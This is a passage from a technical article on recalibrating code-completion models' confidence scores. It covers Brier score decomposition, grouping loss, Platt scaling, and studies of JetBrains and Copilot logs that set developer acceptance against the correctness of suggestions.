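A skill near zero therefore has more than one explanation. In the JetBrains logs, skill after Platt scaling was −0.015, so miscalibration slightly exceeded resolution. The confidence score could have had almost no resolution, or it could have had some resolution that the remaining miscalibration cancelled.

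### Ties, flat stretches and bins

Isotonic regression isn't strictly increasing, because it merges neighbouring groups whose frequencies are in the wrong order. Suppose a map gave the groups at 0.7 and 0.9 the same prediction. The merged group would have three acceptances in eight. Resolution would fall from 0.035 to 0.0225, the limit on skill from 0.17 to 0.11, and the AUC from 0.74 to 0.64. In general, merging groups a and b costs

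wₐw_b / (wₐ + w_b) × (fₐ − f_b)²

of resolution. The cost is zero if developers accept both groups equally often and positive otherwise, so flat stretches can only lower the limit. Isotonic regression can still raise the AUC slightly on its fitting data, since a merger turns wrongly ordered pairs into ties.

A code model's confidence rarely repeats exactly, so a group of suggestions with identical predictions usually has one member. If every group has one member, Murphy's formula gives a resolution equal to the uncertainty and a possible skill of 1, but only in hindsight, because each group's acceptance frequency is just the outcome of its one suggestion. Analysts therefore sort predictions into bins, but Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that Murphy's three terms then no longer sum to the Brier score. The sum also needs the variance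 of the predictions within each bin and their covariance with the outcomes in that bin. For 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than average, the three usual terms came to as much as 25% more than the actual Brier score of 0.19 when there were few bins.

Bins of equal width can make recalibration appear to destroy resolution. If Platt scaling squeezes confidences between 0.5 and 1 into probabilities between 0.21 and 0.29, suggestions that used to fill five of ten bins all land in one. The measured resolution drops to zero, although the ranking is intact. Bins that hold equal numbers of suggestions avoid this because they depend only on the ranking. Siegert's method also avoids it, by scoring the issued, recalibrated and base-rate forecasts and taking the differences between the scores. These differences add up exactly with any recalibration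 method, but the recalibration map has to be fitted on other data, or its overfitting will count as resolution.

### Different suggestions with the same confidence

Calibration is a statement about averages, which can hide differences between individual cases. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) imagine a calibrated classifier that gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer. Half of them could be certain to have it while the other half have a 20% risk, so the average is 60% even though no patient's own risk is 60%.

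Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call the resulting error grouping loss. Let S be the score, C the frequency of the outcome among cases with that score, and Q the true probability for a case given everything known about it. Then

Brier score = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)],

that is, miscalibration plus grouping loss plus irreducible loss. The irreducible part would remain even if the forecaster knew every Q.

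Their worked example has eight cases and a model that looks at only one of two available features:

| Cases | True probability | Model's score | Frequency at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

Kull and Flach sum the errors over both classes, which doubles every figure. On the scale used here, the Brier score of 0.250 consists of 0.031 miscalibration, 0.031 grouping loss and 0.188 irreducible loss. Perfect recalibration raises the skill from −0.07 to 0.07. A model that also used the other feature could distinguish the two certain cases from the rest and reach a skill of 0.20.

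No function of the score can close that gap, because any function gives two cases with a score of 0.9 the same probability. Resolution and grouping loss add up to a fixed amount, the variance of the true probabilities (0.016 + 0.031 = 0.047 in the example). Grouping loss is therefore the resolution a score lacks compared with the best possible forecast from the same information. Reducing it requires a different score that uses more of what is known about the case, which for a code suggestion might be its length, its programming language or the developer's typing speed.

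Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes Q, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on it. They sort cases into bins by score and use half the data to fit a decision tree that divides each bin into regions. They then measure how much outcome frequencies differ between the regions of each bin in the other half, and subtract the differences that sampling noise and bin width would produce.

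They tried this on 15 image classifiers. Most had substantial grouping loss on pictures in unusual styles, such as paintings, toys and tattoos, and isotonic regression did not reduce it. One recalibrated network was strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others, and these errors cancelled out in the calibration curve. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on unfamiliar topics but no sign of it on familiar ones. So a calibrated score doesn't necessarily hide large differences. But the method gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, so a result near zero could also mean that the tree did not separate the relevant groups.

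### Platt scaling on code models

Spiess and colleagues presented the main earlier evidence on code at the International Conference on Software Engineering in Ottawa in April 2025. They tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 (an open model with 16 billion parameters), all of which newer models have since replaced.

| Task | Data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function from a description | 164 problems (HumanEval) and 880 (MBPP) | Passes the tests |
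| Completing a line | 1,988 functions from 50 open-source Python projects (DyPyBench) | Passes the tests, or matches the original line exactly |
| Repairing a one-line bug | 120 bugs (Defects4J) | Passes the tests, or matches the known fix exactly |
| Repairing a one-line bug | 3,000 bugs (ManySStuBs4J) | Matches the known fix exactly |

None of these outcomes involves a developer's choice. They measured confidence by the average and the product of the token probabilities. They also asked the model to judge its own code, either by giving a number or by answering true or false, and for the latter they used the probability of the "true" token. They included output length as a crude baseline. They fitted Platt scaling on four fifths of each dataset and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this five times.

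The average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03 across all models, tasks and measures. Among the useful measures, those that ended with a skill of at least 0.05, it fell from 0.38 to 0.05, so they finished with a higher ECE than the overall average.

If a confidence measure is almost unrelated to correctness, the best slope is close to zero and Platt scaling moves nearly every prediction to the base rate. Spiess and colleagues call this bucket collapse. The scaled measure then has a low ECE, just as a forecaster that always predicts the base rate would. They found this so misleading that they left out the ECE wherever the skill score after scaling was below 0.05.

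Their results for GPT-3.5 on line completion, with passing the tests as the outcome, show which measures collapse:

| Confidence measure | ECE before | Skill before | Skill after Platt scaling | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Average token probability | 0.46 | −0.87 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| True-or-false verdict | 0.16 | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
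| Number stated by the model | 0.42 | −0.92 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Length of the output | 0.46 | −0.99 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

ECE before scaling is a poor guide to what recalibration can achieve. Average token probability and output length both had an ECE of 0.46 before scaling, but only average token probability had any skill afterwards. It also had the higher AUC, as expected from the argument about ranking. Across all tasks for GPT-3.5, Spiess and colleagues found a strong relationship between AUC and skill after scaling, but only a limited one between AUC and ECE.

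For all three models, the token-based measures reached a skill of 0.07 to 0.09 on line completion, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.68. If the scores of right and wrong completions followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUC of 0.68 and a base rate of 33% would limit skill to about 0.09. Platt scaling had therefore probably achieved most of the skill these scores allowed. The geometric mean, the formula later used on the JetBrains logs, did slightly but consistently better than the other two measures.

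The other tasks gave mixed results. When writing functions for HumanEval, GPT-3.5 reached a skill of 0.15 with the product of token probabilities, while CodeGen2 stayed between 0 and 0.03 with either token-based measure. For program repair, Spiess and colleagues conclude that no measure had any skill after rescaling. Their figures include values of up to 0.05, but most measures ended below zero on the set of 120 bugs.

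In this failure through weak signal, the curve may be right and the data unchanged, but the score has too little resolution for the outcome in question. The same score can be weak for one outcome and strong for another. When Spiess and colleagues counted a line as correct only if it matched the original exactly, the skill of the token-based measures rose to between 0.30 and 0.43, with the same completions and confidences. Token probabilities unsurprisingly predict a textual match much better than working code. For GPT-3.5, about half of the lines that passed the tests did not match the original.

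A better score can also raise the limit. Spiess and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, each labeled correct or incorrect, before asking for its true-or-false verdict. Skill after Platt scaling remained at zero when the examples were random, but rose to 0.15, about twice what the token probabilities achieved, when they were chosen for their similarity to the case at hand. The similar examples added information missing from the original score, which no recalibration map could have done.

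### A map moved to another task

Spiess and colleagues also fitted a Platt map on one task and applied it to another. This worked well between the two sets of function-writing problems. With a version of the true-or-false verdict, average skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12, and the ECE improved from 0.07 to 0.05. But when they fitted a map to the product of token probabilities on line completion and applied it to function writing, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54.

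Weak signal can't explain that drop, because a map with a positive slope doesn't change the resolution on the new task, and a map fitted to the same scores achieved a skill of 0.12 there. All of the loss must be miscalibration. Two differences between the tasks probably account for most of it. GPT-3.5 passed the tests on 33% of the lines but on 65% and 72% of the function-writing problems. A whole function also has many more tokens than a line, so the product of its token probabilities is far smaller, and the transferred map would have converted those products into near-zero probabilities of passing.

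Resolution limits how high skill can go, but miscalibration can push it far below zero. A collapsed map has a low ECE and a skill near zero, and refitting it to more data of the same kind changes nothing. Refitting does repair a misplaced map, which has a high ECE and a strongly negative skill. Spiess and colleagues found that the refit can take more than 64 labelled examples to beat the base rate, with further gains into the hundreds. An editor with millions of users can easily collect that many, but the requirement is a real obstacle for a new task with no logs.

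### Better calibration without better abstention

A tool may use a score to decide whether to keep a prediction or defer to a person. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested whether recalibration improves such decisions. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, including CodeBERT and CodeLlama, for two classification tasks: detecting vulnerable C functions and predicting whether a program would run correctly, give wrong output, time out or crash. For each model, they computed thirteen uncertainty signals and recalibrated them with temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, fitted on separate data. The outcome was whether the model's label was correct.

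The rejection decisions were judged by removing the least certain predictions step by step, plotting the accuracy of the rest, and taking the area under that curve. Random rejection leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so its area is about equal to the model's overall accuracy.

When CodeBERT was used to detect vulnerabilities, isotonic regression cut the ECE of one signal, the entropy of the predicted probabilities, from 12.9% to 2.2%, but the area under the curve stayed near 0.754. Because CodeBERT was only 63% accurate, this signal was useful before recalibration, and it was equally useful afterwards.

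The most extreme case was mutual information, another entropy-based signal, in predicting program defects. For CodeBERT, isotonic regression reduced its ECE from 72.13% to a nearly perfect 0.10% and its Brier score from 0.699 to 0.132, but the recalibrated signal had zero skill. CodeBERT labels 84.4% of the programs correctly, so forecasting 84.4% every time would also score 0.844 × 0.156 = 0.132. CodeBERT's ordinary confidence, recalibrated the same way, had a Brier score of 0.113 and therefore a skill of 0.14. Across the seven models, the area for recalibrated mutual information was between 0.772 and 0.843, about what random rejection would achieve at their accuracies of 76% to 85%. Stronger signals reached 0.915 to 0.928.

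Rathnasuriya and Yang conclude that recalibration often improves calibration scores without consistently improving decisions about when to abstain. As they point out, this was inevitable for Platt scaling with a positive slope. It preserves the ranking, so rejecting the lowest-scoring 20% removes the same predictions before and after recalibration. The experiment is mainly useful for showing how often a very low ECE accompanies a poor ranking, and how much the signals differ. It doesn't cover code generation, where one score must represent a whole sequence of tokens.

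They also use "bucket collapse" for something slightly different, the flat steps of isotonic regression. If a threshold falls on a large step, the tool has to choose arbitrarily among predictions with equal probabilities. Platt scaling rarely has this problem. Even if it compresses every prediction into the range from 25.9% to 26.1%, it preserves their order, so a tool that needs only the top tenth can still find it.

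Squeezing confidence scores too far can also do harm. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports Platt scaling for CodeLlama's solutions to short Python problems. The ECE fell from 0.108 to 0.062, but the Brier score rose from 0.220 to 0.248. If the map was strictly increasing, resolution and uncertainty did not change, so the Brier score's miscalibration term must have grown by 0.028 even though the ECE fell. Binning could explain the difference. If nearly all predictions ended up close to 50% and 44% of the solutions were right, the ECE would be about 0.06 and the Brier score about 0.25, close to the reported values. Solutions with true chances of 30% and 60% would then share a bin, and their errors would largely cancel in the ECE but not in the Brier score.

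## The test on 24 million code suggestions in JetBrains IDEs

Spiess and colleagues had checked suggestions against tests and known fixes. Koohestani and colleagues, a group that includes three of the same researchers, studied whether recalibrated confidence also predicts what developers do. They fitted Platt maps to about 20,000 artificial completions and applied them to six months of logs from JetBrains editors. This difference between the fitting data and the test data affects how to interpret nearly every result. They also surveyed 153 developers about how an editor should display confidence.

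### Fitting on masked code

The fitting data came from an internal collection of code files that did not overlap with the model's training data. A program called Calibrate-CC hid a run of lines in each file and gave the model, Mellum-4b, the code before and after the gap, along with three related files. The model generated the missing lines, and the program recorded the model's confidence.

| Language | Examples | Average context (tokens) | Average hidden span (tokens) |
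|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 6,151 | 6,789 | 65 |
| Python | 6,900 | 12,901 | 61 |
| Kotlin | 6,988 | 5,874 | 70 |
| All | 20,039 | 8,575 | 65 |

According to Pavlichenko and colleagues, Mellum supports a context of 8,192 tokens, so many of the Python examples probably lost part of theirs.

No developer saw these completions, so Koohestani and colleagues needed a substitute for acceptance. They assumed that developers are more likely to accept a suggestion the closer it is to the expected code, and measured closeness as

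similarity = 1 − L / (length of the longer text),

where L is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A similarity of at least 0.5 counts as a success and anything lower as a failure. Here is how the rule would treat three invented suggestions if the hidden line were `return total / count`:

| Suggestion | Edits | Similarity | Label |
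|---|---|---|---|
| `return total * count` | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| `return total / len(items)` | 9 | 0.64 | 1 |
| `return statistics.mean(items)` | 18 | 0.38 | 0 |

The first suggestion multiplies instead of dividing and still counts as a success. The third computes the average correctly and counts as a failure.

Koohestani and colleagues justify the cut at 0.5 by noting that developers almost never accept part of a suggestion. This is a good reason to use a binary outcome for the logs, but not for masked code, where similarities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and the cut throws away much more information.

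The researchers fitted one map to all the examples and a separate map for each language. They describe the input to these maps both as the average log-probability of the tokens and as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the exact shape of their curves is unclear.

### The logs

The logs cover 1 January to 1 July 2025 and contain 24,767,961 suggestions from 759,983 devices in 3,963,331 sessions. The Python records include about 566,000 from Jupyter notebooks.

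| Language | Suggestions | Share | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 11,938,231 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Python | 9,460,897 | 38.2% | 24.3% |
| Kotlin | 3,368,833 | 13.6% | 23.4% |
| All | 24,767,961 | 100% | 26.0% |

The test covered 24 million suggestions, but the average device contributed only 33 in six months. Spiess and colleagues had found that a refitted map can need more than 64 labelled examples to beat the base rate, so a typical device's history is too short to fit a separate map.

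The language mix also differs from the fitting data, where each language had about a third of the examples. Acceptance rates for the product can also vary. Pavlichenko and colleagues report 34% for Java, 31% for Kotlin and 34% for Python in JetBrains' cloud completion, also as a share of the suggestions shown. Their Python rate is almost ten percentage points higher than the rate in these logs.

### Better calibration without skill

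The results on the logs, with the language-specific maps included, were:

| Suggestions | Map | ECE | Maximum error | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.301 | 0.495 | 0.300 | −0.558 |
| All | General | 0.092 | 0.465 | 0.195 | −0.015 |
| Java | None | 0.300 | 0.488 | 0.308 | −0.524 |
| Java | General | 0.082 | 0.444 | 0.203 | −0.006 |
| Java | Java only | 0.100 | 0.443 | 0.206 | −0.022 |
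| Python | None | 0.298 | 0.491 | 0.288 | −0.567 |
| Python | General | 0.096 | 0.469 | 0.187 | −0.018 |
| Python | Python only | 0.083 | 0.478 | 0.185 | −0.005 |
| Kotlin | None | 0.317 | 0.535 | 0.304 | −0.694 |
| Kotlin | General | 0.112 | 0.572 | 0.190 | −0.059 |
| Kotlin | Kotlin only | 0.116 | 0.570 | 0.191 | −0.065 |

The model's raw confidence was far too high. Developers accepted 26% of suggestions, but its confidence averaged 56%, assuming it was overconfident at every level. The general map cut the ECE by 69% and the Brier score by 35%. But always predicting 26% would have given a Brier score of 0.192, slightly better than the map's 0.195. The Brier skill score was below zero in all three languages, whichever map Koohestani and colleagues used.

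A Platt map can set its slope to zero and predict the base rate of its fitting data. A map fitted to a random half of the logs would therefore almost certainly have had zero or better skill on the other half. The general map's skill was slightly negative, so the move from masked code to real suggestions must have reduced it. Koohestani and colleagues did not test a single map fitted to the pooled logs, which would have separated the effect of the move from the weakness of the signal.

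Separate maps for each language helped little. The Python map was somewhat better than the general one on Python, but the Java and Kotlin maps were worse than the general one on their own languages. Koohestani and colleagues conclude that the general map is more stable because it draws on more varied data. Another possible explanation is that all four maps were fitted to masked code, and specialising by language can't correct an error that comes from the masking.

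Recalibration hardly changed the maximum error. At least one bin of suggestions still had a predicted probability 46.5 percentage points away from its acceptance rate. This may not be noise, because with 24 million records, even a bin with one in ten thousand suggestions would hold about 2,500. The bin could contain suggestions with very high confidence scores that developers rarely accept, a pattern no increasing curve can fit, or it could be so small that the gap is due to chance. A reliability diagram would show which, but the study doesn't include one.

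### Maps that learn from each developer

Developers differ in what they accept, so Koohestani and colleagues also tried maps that keep learning from one person's choices. Each map can start as the general one and then works through that developer's suggestions in order:

1. Take the next window of suggestions, a fixed number of them.
2. Predict all of them with the map as it stood before the window, and score the predictions.
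3. Refit the slope and intercept on the developer's recent history, including this window.
4. Move the window forward and repeat.

No prediction uses outcomes from its own window. The base-rate forecast starts at the average acceptance rate and also updates after every window. To have positive skill, a personal map therefore has to beat a running estimate of how often the developer accepts suggestions, which is harder than beating a constant 26%.

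One version had a map for each person and the other a map for each combination of person and project. Koohestani and colleagues also split the results by how many suggestions each map had to learn from. The figures are averages over people or person–project pairs, and those after ± are standard deviations:

| Map | Activity | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per person | All | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0.020 ± 0.107 |
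| | Low | 0.070 | 0.170 | 0.009 ± 0.113 |
| | Average | 0.066 | 0.169 | 0.016 ± 0.128 |
| | High | 0.065 | 0.164 | 0.024 ± 0.096 |
| Per person and project | All | 0.068 | 0.165 | 0.013 ± 0.128 |
| | Low | 0.095 | 0.179 | −0.040 ± 0.201 |
| | Average | 0.072 | 0.169 | 0.003 ± 0.138 |
| | High | 0.065 | 0.163 | 0.012 ± 0.120 |

Skill turned positive and rose with activity, but it stayed well under 0.05, the German weather service's minimum for a good forecast. It also varied so widely that, if individual developers' skills were normally distributed with this mean and standard deviation, more than two in five would have been below zero. Splitting by project lowered skill for pairs with little data and never helped on average, probably because it shortens each history.

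Most of the fall in the Brier score, from 0.195 with the general map to 0.166 in the personal results, has little to do with confidence. A Brier score of 0.166 and a skill of 0.020 imply that the running acceptance rate alone scored about 0.169, so adding confidence improved the score by only about 0.003. The averaging also differs, since the general result weights every suggestion equally, which lets heavy users dominate, while the personal results weight every developer equally.

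The ECE isn't comparable either, because chance alone raises it, especially in small windows. If a forecaster correctly gives every suggestion a 26% chance of acceptance, the average gap between that prediction and the observed acceptance rate is still about 0.08 in a window of 20 suggestions and 0.035 in a window of 100. An ECE of 0.066 could therefore come from a well-calibrated map in short windows or a mediocre one in long windows.

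Koohestani and colleagues give conflicting advice on developers with little history. They call the general map the most reliable option when data are scarce in their summary of the experiment, but suggest in their discussion that new users get no calibration at all and switch to a personal map later. Their results support using the general map, at least if the editor uses confidence as a probability, because raw confidence had a skill of −0.558. A personal map could probably start early too, since even the low-activity group had a slightly positive skill.

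### Did reliability improve?

Koohestani and colleagues write in their October 2025 abstract that general Platt scaling "does not, on average, improve the reliability of model confidence signals". But their summary of the same experiment begins, "Calibration improves model confidence reliability across languages and datasets." Both statements are defensible because "reliability" has a different meaning in each.

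The general map made confidence much more reliable in the meteorologists' sense, which is calibration. It did not make confidence reliable in the everyday sense of a signal that a developer can act on, because recalibrated confidence predicted acceptance no better than the average acceptance rate (the base rate) did. The abstract makes sense only with the everyday meaning of "reliable", and the summary only with the technical one. The summary also describes the general map as "on par with or slightly better than" the base rate, although the map's skill on the logs was negative in every language.

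Koohestani and colleagues presented the work at FSE 2026, a software engineering conference, on 8 July 2026 and changed the wording in their conference abstract. They now write that the general map does not "consistently improve the usefulness of confidence as a reliability signal", which is closer to the results than the earlier wording. The abstract gives no new figures for calibration or skill, so the numbers here still come from the 2025 version.

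Whether recalibration is useful depends on what the editor does with the confidence score. If it shows developers a percentage, replacing an average of about 56% with something closer to 26% is a real improvement. If it only picks the most promising suggestions, an order-preserving map can't help because the ranking stays the same. Koohestani and colleagues had originally asked whether recalibrated confidence correlates better with behaviour than raw confidence does. Such a map can't change rank correlation either, so for that measure the answer was no regardless of the data.

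### How much signal could remain

Koohestani and colleagues report neither resolution nor AUC, so we can't tell from the skill of −0.015 alone how much information the confidence scores carry about acceptance. We can, however, use their table to put limits on that amount. The calculation below is not in the study, and it is approximate because it uses binned errors.

Rearranging Murphy's formula gives the highest skill that any recalibration of the same scores could reach:

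highest skill = observed skill + miscalibration / uncertainty.

Only the miscalibration is missing, and the two reported errors bracket it:

ECE² ≤ miscalibration ≤ ECE × maximum error.

The left side holds because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The right side holds because no bin's gap exceeds the maximum error, so each squared gap is at most the gap times that maximum. For the general map, miscalibration lies between 0.092² = 0.0085 and 0.092 × 0.465 = 0.043. The map's Brier score exceeds the base rate's by 0.003, so its resolution is 0.003 less than its miscalibration, or between about 0.006 and 0.040. Dividing the resolution by the uncertainty of 0.192 gives a highest possible skill between about 0.03 and 0.21.

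| Suggestions | Skill with the general map | Highest skill after ideal recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.015 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Java | −0.006 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| Python | −0.018 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Kotlin | −0.059 | 0.01 to 0.30 |

The lower limit is firmer. A map that gave every suggestion the same probability and missed the acceptance rate by 9.2 percentage points would have an ECE of 0.092, like the general map, but a skill of −0.044. The general map's skill was higher, so it must have separated likely acceptances from unlikely ones to some extent. Errors that cancel within a bin don't weaken this argument, because they would mean that the true miscalibration, and therefore the resolution, is even higher.

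The upper limit is hard to believe because it requires a fifth of all suggestions to sit in bins with a calibration error of 46.5 points while the rest are exactly calibrated. Large maximum errors usually come from bins with few cases, so the true value is probably much nearer to 0.03 than to 0.21, though the published figures aren't enough to prove it. If confidence, on some scale, were normally distributed with equal variance among accepted and dismissed suggestions, those two limits would correspond to AUCs of about 0.61 and 0.78.

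Platt scaling does not change resolution, so the entire 0.105 drop in the Brier score came from lower miscalibration. Platt scaling therefore removed between 71% and 92% of the miscalibration in the raw scores.

Skill can therefore be near zero even when confidence carries some information about acceptance. The logs are consistent with a weak signal and a poorly fitted recalibration map. At the lower limit, every bin would be off by the same 9.2 points. If all the predictions were too high, subtracting 9.2 points from each would raise skill to 0.03, and further recalibration would not improve it.

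### An inconsistency in the fitting data

Koohestani and colleagues also scored the maps on the masked code, but the results are suspect. The general map has a Brier score of 0.228, compared with 0.134 for the base rate, which gives a skill of −0.698. They fitted the map to these same examples. Maximum likelihood could have produced a flat line at the base rate, so it is very unlikely to have produced a curve that scores so much worse.

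The calibration errors also show that an uncertainty of 0.134 is too low. With an ECE of 0.041 and a maximum error of 0.368, miscalibration can be at most about 0.015. Resolution can't be negative, so the uncertainty must be at least 0.228 − 0.015 = 0.213. That requires a success rate between 31% and 69%, whereas 0.134 corresponds to a rate of 16% or 84%. Binning can't explain the difference, because with ten equal-width bins, even the most extreme arrangement of cases inside the bins would lower the minimum only to 0.16.

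The same contradiction appears in each language:

| Masked code | Reported Brier score of the base rate | Minimum implied by the general map's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.126 | 0.215 |
| Python | 0.148 | 0.196 |
| Kotlin | 0.124 | 0.216 |
| All | 0.134 | 0.213 |

Using the raw similarities instead of cutting them at 0.5 would not remove the inconsistency, because the argument works for any outcome between 0 and 1, with the variance of the outcome as the uncertainty. So the figures can't all refer to the same examples with the same labels. It isn't clear from the figures which one doesn't fit with the others, or why. Finding the cause would require tracing the baseline through the code, which Koohestani and colleagues put in a replication package on Zenodo, a research archive.

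If the baseline is the faulty figure, skill on the masked code was between −0.07 and 0.09 rather than −0.698, since a base-rate Brier score can't exceed 0.25. The results on the logs don't have this problem, because their base-rate Brier scores of 0.202, 0.184 and 0.179 are exactly what acceptance rates of 28.1%, 24.3% and 23.4% imply.

If the ECE of 0.041 on the masked code is sound, it suggests that the logistic curve did not quite fit even the data it came from, since sampling noise would produce an ECE of only about 0.01 with this many examples in ten bins. The ECE on the logs was more than twice as high. The curve's poor fit may explain part of that miscalibration, but the change of data probably explains more.

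### Filtered suggestions from one small model

JetBrains may have weakened the link between confidence and acceptance in the logs by filtering suggestions before showing them. JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes a small classifier that runs on the developer's machine and determines in one or two milliseconds whether to show a suggestion. Its inputs include the scores and entropy of the tokens, which are closely related to confidence. By March 2025 it covered Mellum's cloud completions in Python, Java and Kotlin, the same languages as in the logs. Koohestani and colleagues don't say whether it filtered the suggestions they analysed.

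Such a filter can make a useful confidence score look useless. Suppose a model generates 1,000 suggestions with high confidence, of which developers would accept 30%, and 1,000 with low confidence, of which they would accept 10%. Ideal recalibration would give a skill of 0.06. Now suppose a filter hides 800 of the low-confidence suggestions and keeps the 200 that look best by other criteria, and developers accept 25% of those. The highest possible skill on the displayed suggestions is then only 0.002.

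De Moor and colleagues explain that JetBrains' engineers have to switch off existing filters when they collect data to train a new one, because otherwise the labels would be biased. The low skill measured in the logs may therefore be accurate for suggestions that have already passed a filter but an underestimate for the model's unfiltered output.

The fitting data and the logs may also not involve exactly the same model. Koohestani and colleagues link to the public base version of Mellum-4b. Pavlichenko and colleagues say the models in JetBrains' editors are similar but not identical to the public ones, and have historically been trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion. Fine-tuning also changes the length of the output. On their benchmark, the base version generates about 16 lines per completion, while the versions fine-tuned for completion generate 7 or 8. The public and production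 models perform almost equally well on offline tests, but equally good models can still have different confidences, so a map fitted to one may not suit the other.

Offline tests can miss differences of this kind. In *Worth Accepting*, the person who led the evaluations of the first Mellum recalls a mistake in the format of requests to the model. Every earlier stage of testing missed it, and it was discovered only when the team ran the model inside the editors.

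This evidence comes from one small model, one company's editors and three programming languages. Koohestani and colleagues warn that larger models may be calibrated differently, that users of other editors may have different habits, and that languages such as C++ or Haskell may not follow the same pattern. *Worth Accepting* calls Mellum "definitely not a frontier model" and mentions that a successor, Mellum2, is already out. A stronger model would probably write better suggestions, but its confidence might not predict any better which ones developers accept.

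## Acceptance, retention and correctness as different targets

Developers dismiss good code and accept bad code, so a forecast of acceptance is not a forecast of quality. Studies of code models use at least five outcomes as labels, and each records a different event:

| Label | A suggestion succeeds if | Suggestions it can describe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | the developer inserts it | Displayed ones |
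| Retention | its text is still in the code after a set time, whole or nearly whole | Accepted ones |
| Exact match | it is identical to what a person wrote at that point | Any with a finished file to compare |
| Passing tests | the program passes its tests with the suggestion in place | Any with tests |
| Security | the program passes its tests and no known attack on it succeeds | Any with tests and attacks |

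Spiess and colleagues measured correctness with tests and exact matches. Koohestani and colleagues fitted their maps to a looser form of exact match and scored them on acceptance.

### Four suggestions under five labels

For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use an early version of GitHub Copilot, which shows completions as grey text at the cursor, much as JetBrains' editors do. The first three cases below come from their sessions, with some details invented to fill in every label (for example, that the dismissed loop worked). The fourth case is entirely invented.

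| Suggestion | Accepted | Retained | Exact match | Passes tests | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but dismissed: a loop, when the programmer prefers recursion | No | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong but accepted: opens a file as read-only, and the program then tries to write to it | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accepted, then rewritten: 15 lines, of which the programmer keeps only the branching structure | Yes | No | No | No | No |
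| Right code at the wrong moment: the correct next line, while the programmer is still typing a comment | No | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Acceptance and test results disagree in all four cases. Retained code can also be wrong. The programmer with the read-only file never found the error, tried to fix it by adding unrelated code and failed to finish the task, so the faulty line would have counted as retained. The 15 lines meet only the acceptance label, but they gave the programmer a structure to build on.

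### What a press of the Tab key means

Barke and colleagues distinguish two ways of working with Copilot. In acceleration mode, programmers know what to write next and want to write it faster. They check whether a suggestion looks like the code they have in mind, and they often reject long ones almost unread. One programmer dismissed 16 lines after four seconds. In exploration mode, programmers are unsure how to proceed and use suggestions to find out. One accepted a 40-line block because it was close enough to modify. The 20 participants spent 249 minutes interacting with Copilot in exploration mode and 105 minutes in acceleration mode.

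A programmer could therefore reject the same 40 lines in one mode (a label of 0) and accept them in the other (a label of 1). Accepting code in acceleration mode is close to confirming that it matches the programmer's intention, while in exploration mode it may only mean that the code is worth a closer look.

Some programmers accept suggestions first and check them later. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, recorded 21 programmers using the August 2022 version of Copilot, then asked them to label what they were doing at each moment. The programmers accepted 34% of 1,024 suggestions. They sometimes accepted one without fully checking it because they wanted to see the code with syntax colouring, or because Copilot offered one line at a time and they couldn't judge the first line without the rest. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted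 this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked beforehand.

The probability of acceptance ranged from 0.12 to 0.98 depending on what the programmer was doing while the suggestion was on the screen. The labels exaggerate this range, since one of them means accepting without a complete check. Still, an editor's log doesn't record the programmer's state of mind. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) makes the problem explicit. A model trained on logs can estimate only an average over the hidden states:

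P(accept | code, suggestion) = Σ P(state | code, suggestion) × P(accept | code, suggestion, state).

If a developer would accept a suggestion 70% of the time when looking for ideas and 10% of the time when following a plan, and both states are equally likely, the best forecast from a log that doesn't record the state is 40%. This forecast is calibrated overall, but it is 30 percentage points too low in the first state and 30 too high in the second. No recalibration map can remove this error, which is called grouping loss.

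These observations come from small groups using a tool that is now four years old, but newer work describes similar habits. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers "trust but verify", treating suggestions as drafts and often generating code before settling on a design. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) compared accepted with rejected suggestions. Accepted ones came from developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates, followed longer gaps between suggestions, had less code before the cursor and appeared in older versions of the editor. The comparison covered only habits, projects and circumstances, not the suggested code, so it doesn't show that the code matters less, but it does show that the acceptance label reflects much besides the code.

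### How long accepted code lasts

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, measured retention for 2,047 Copilot users, who accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. Text counts as mostly unchanged if the later edits amount to less than a third of it. The correlations are between each user's share of accepted suggestions left unchanged and how productive the user felt with Copilot, averaged over 12 survey questions:

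| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Correlation of unchanged share with perceived productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% | 0.06 |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% | 0.04 |
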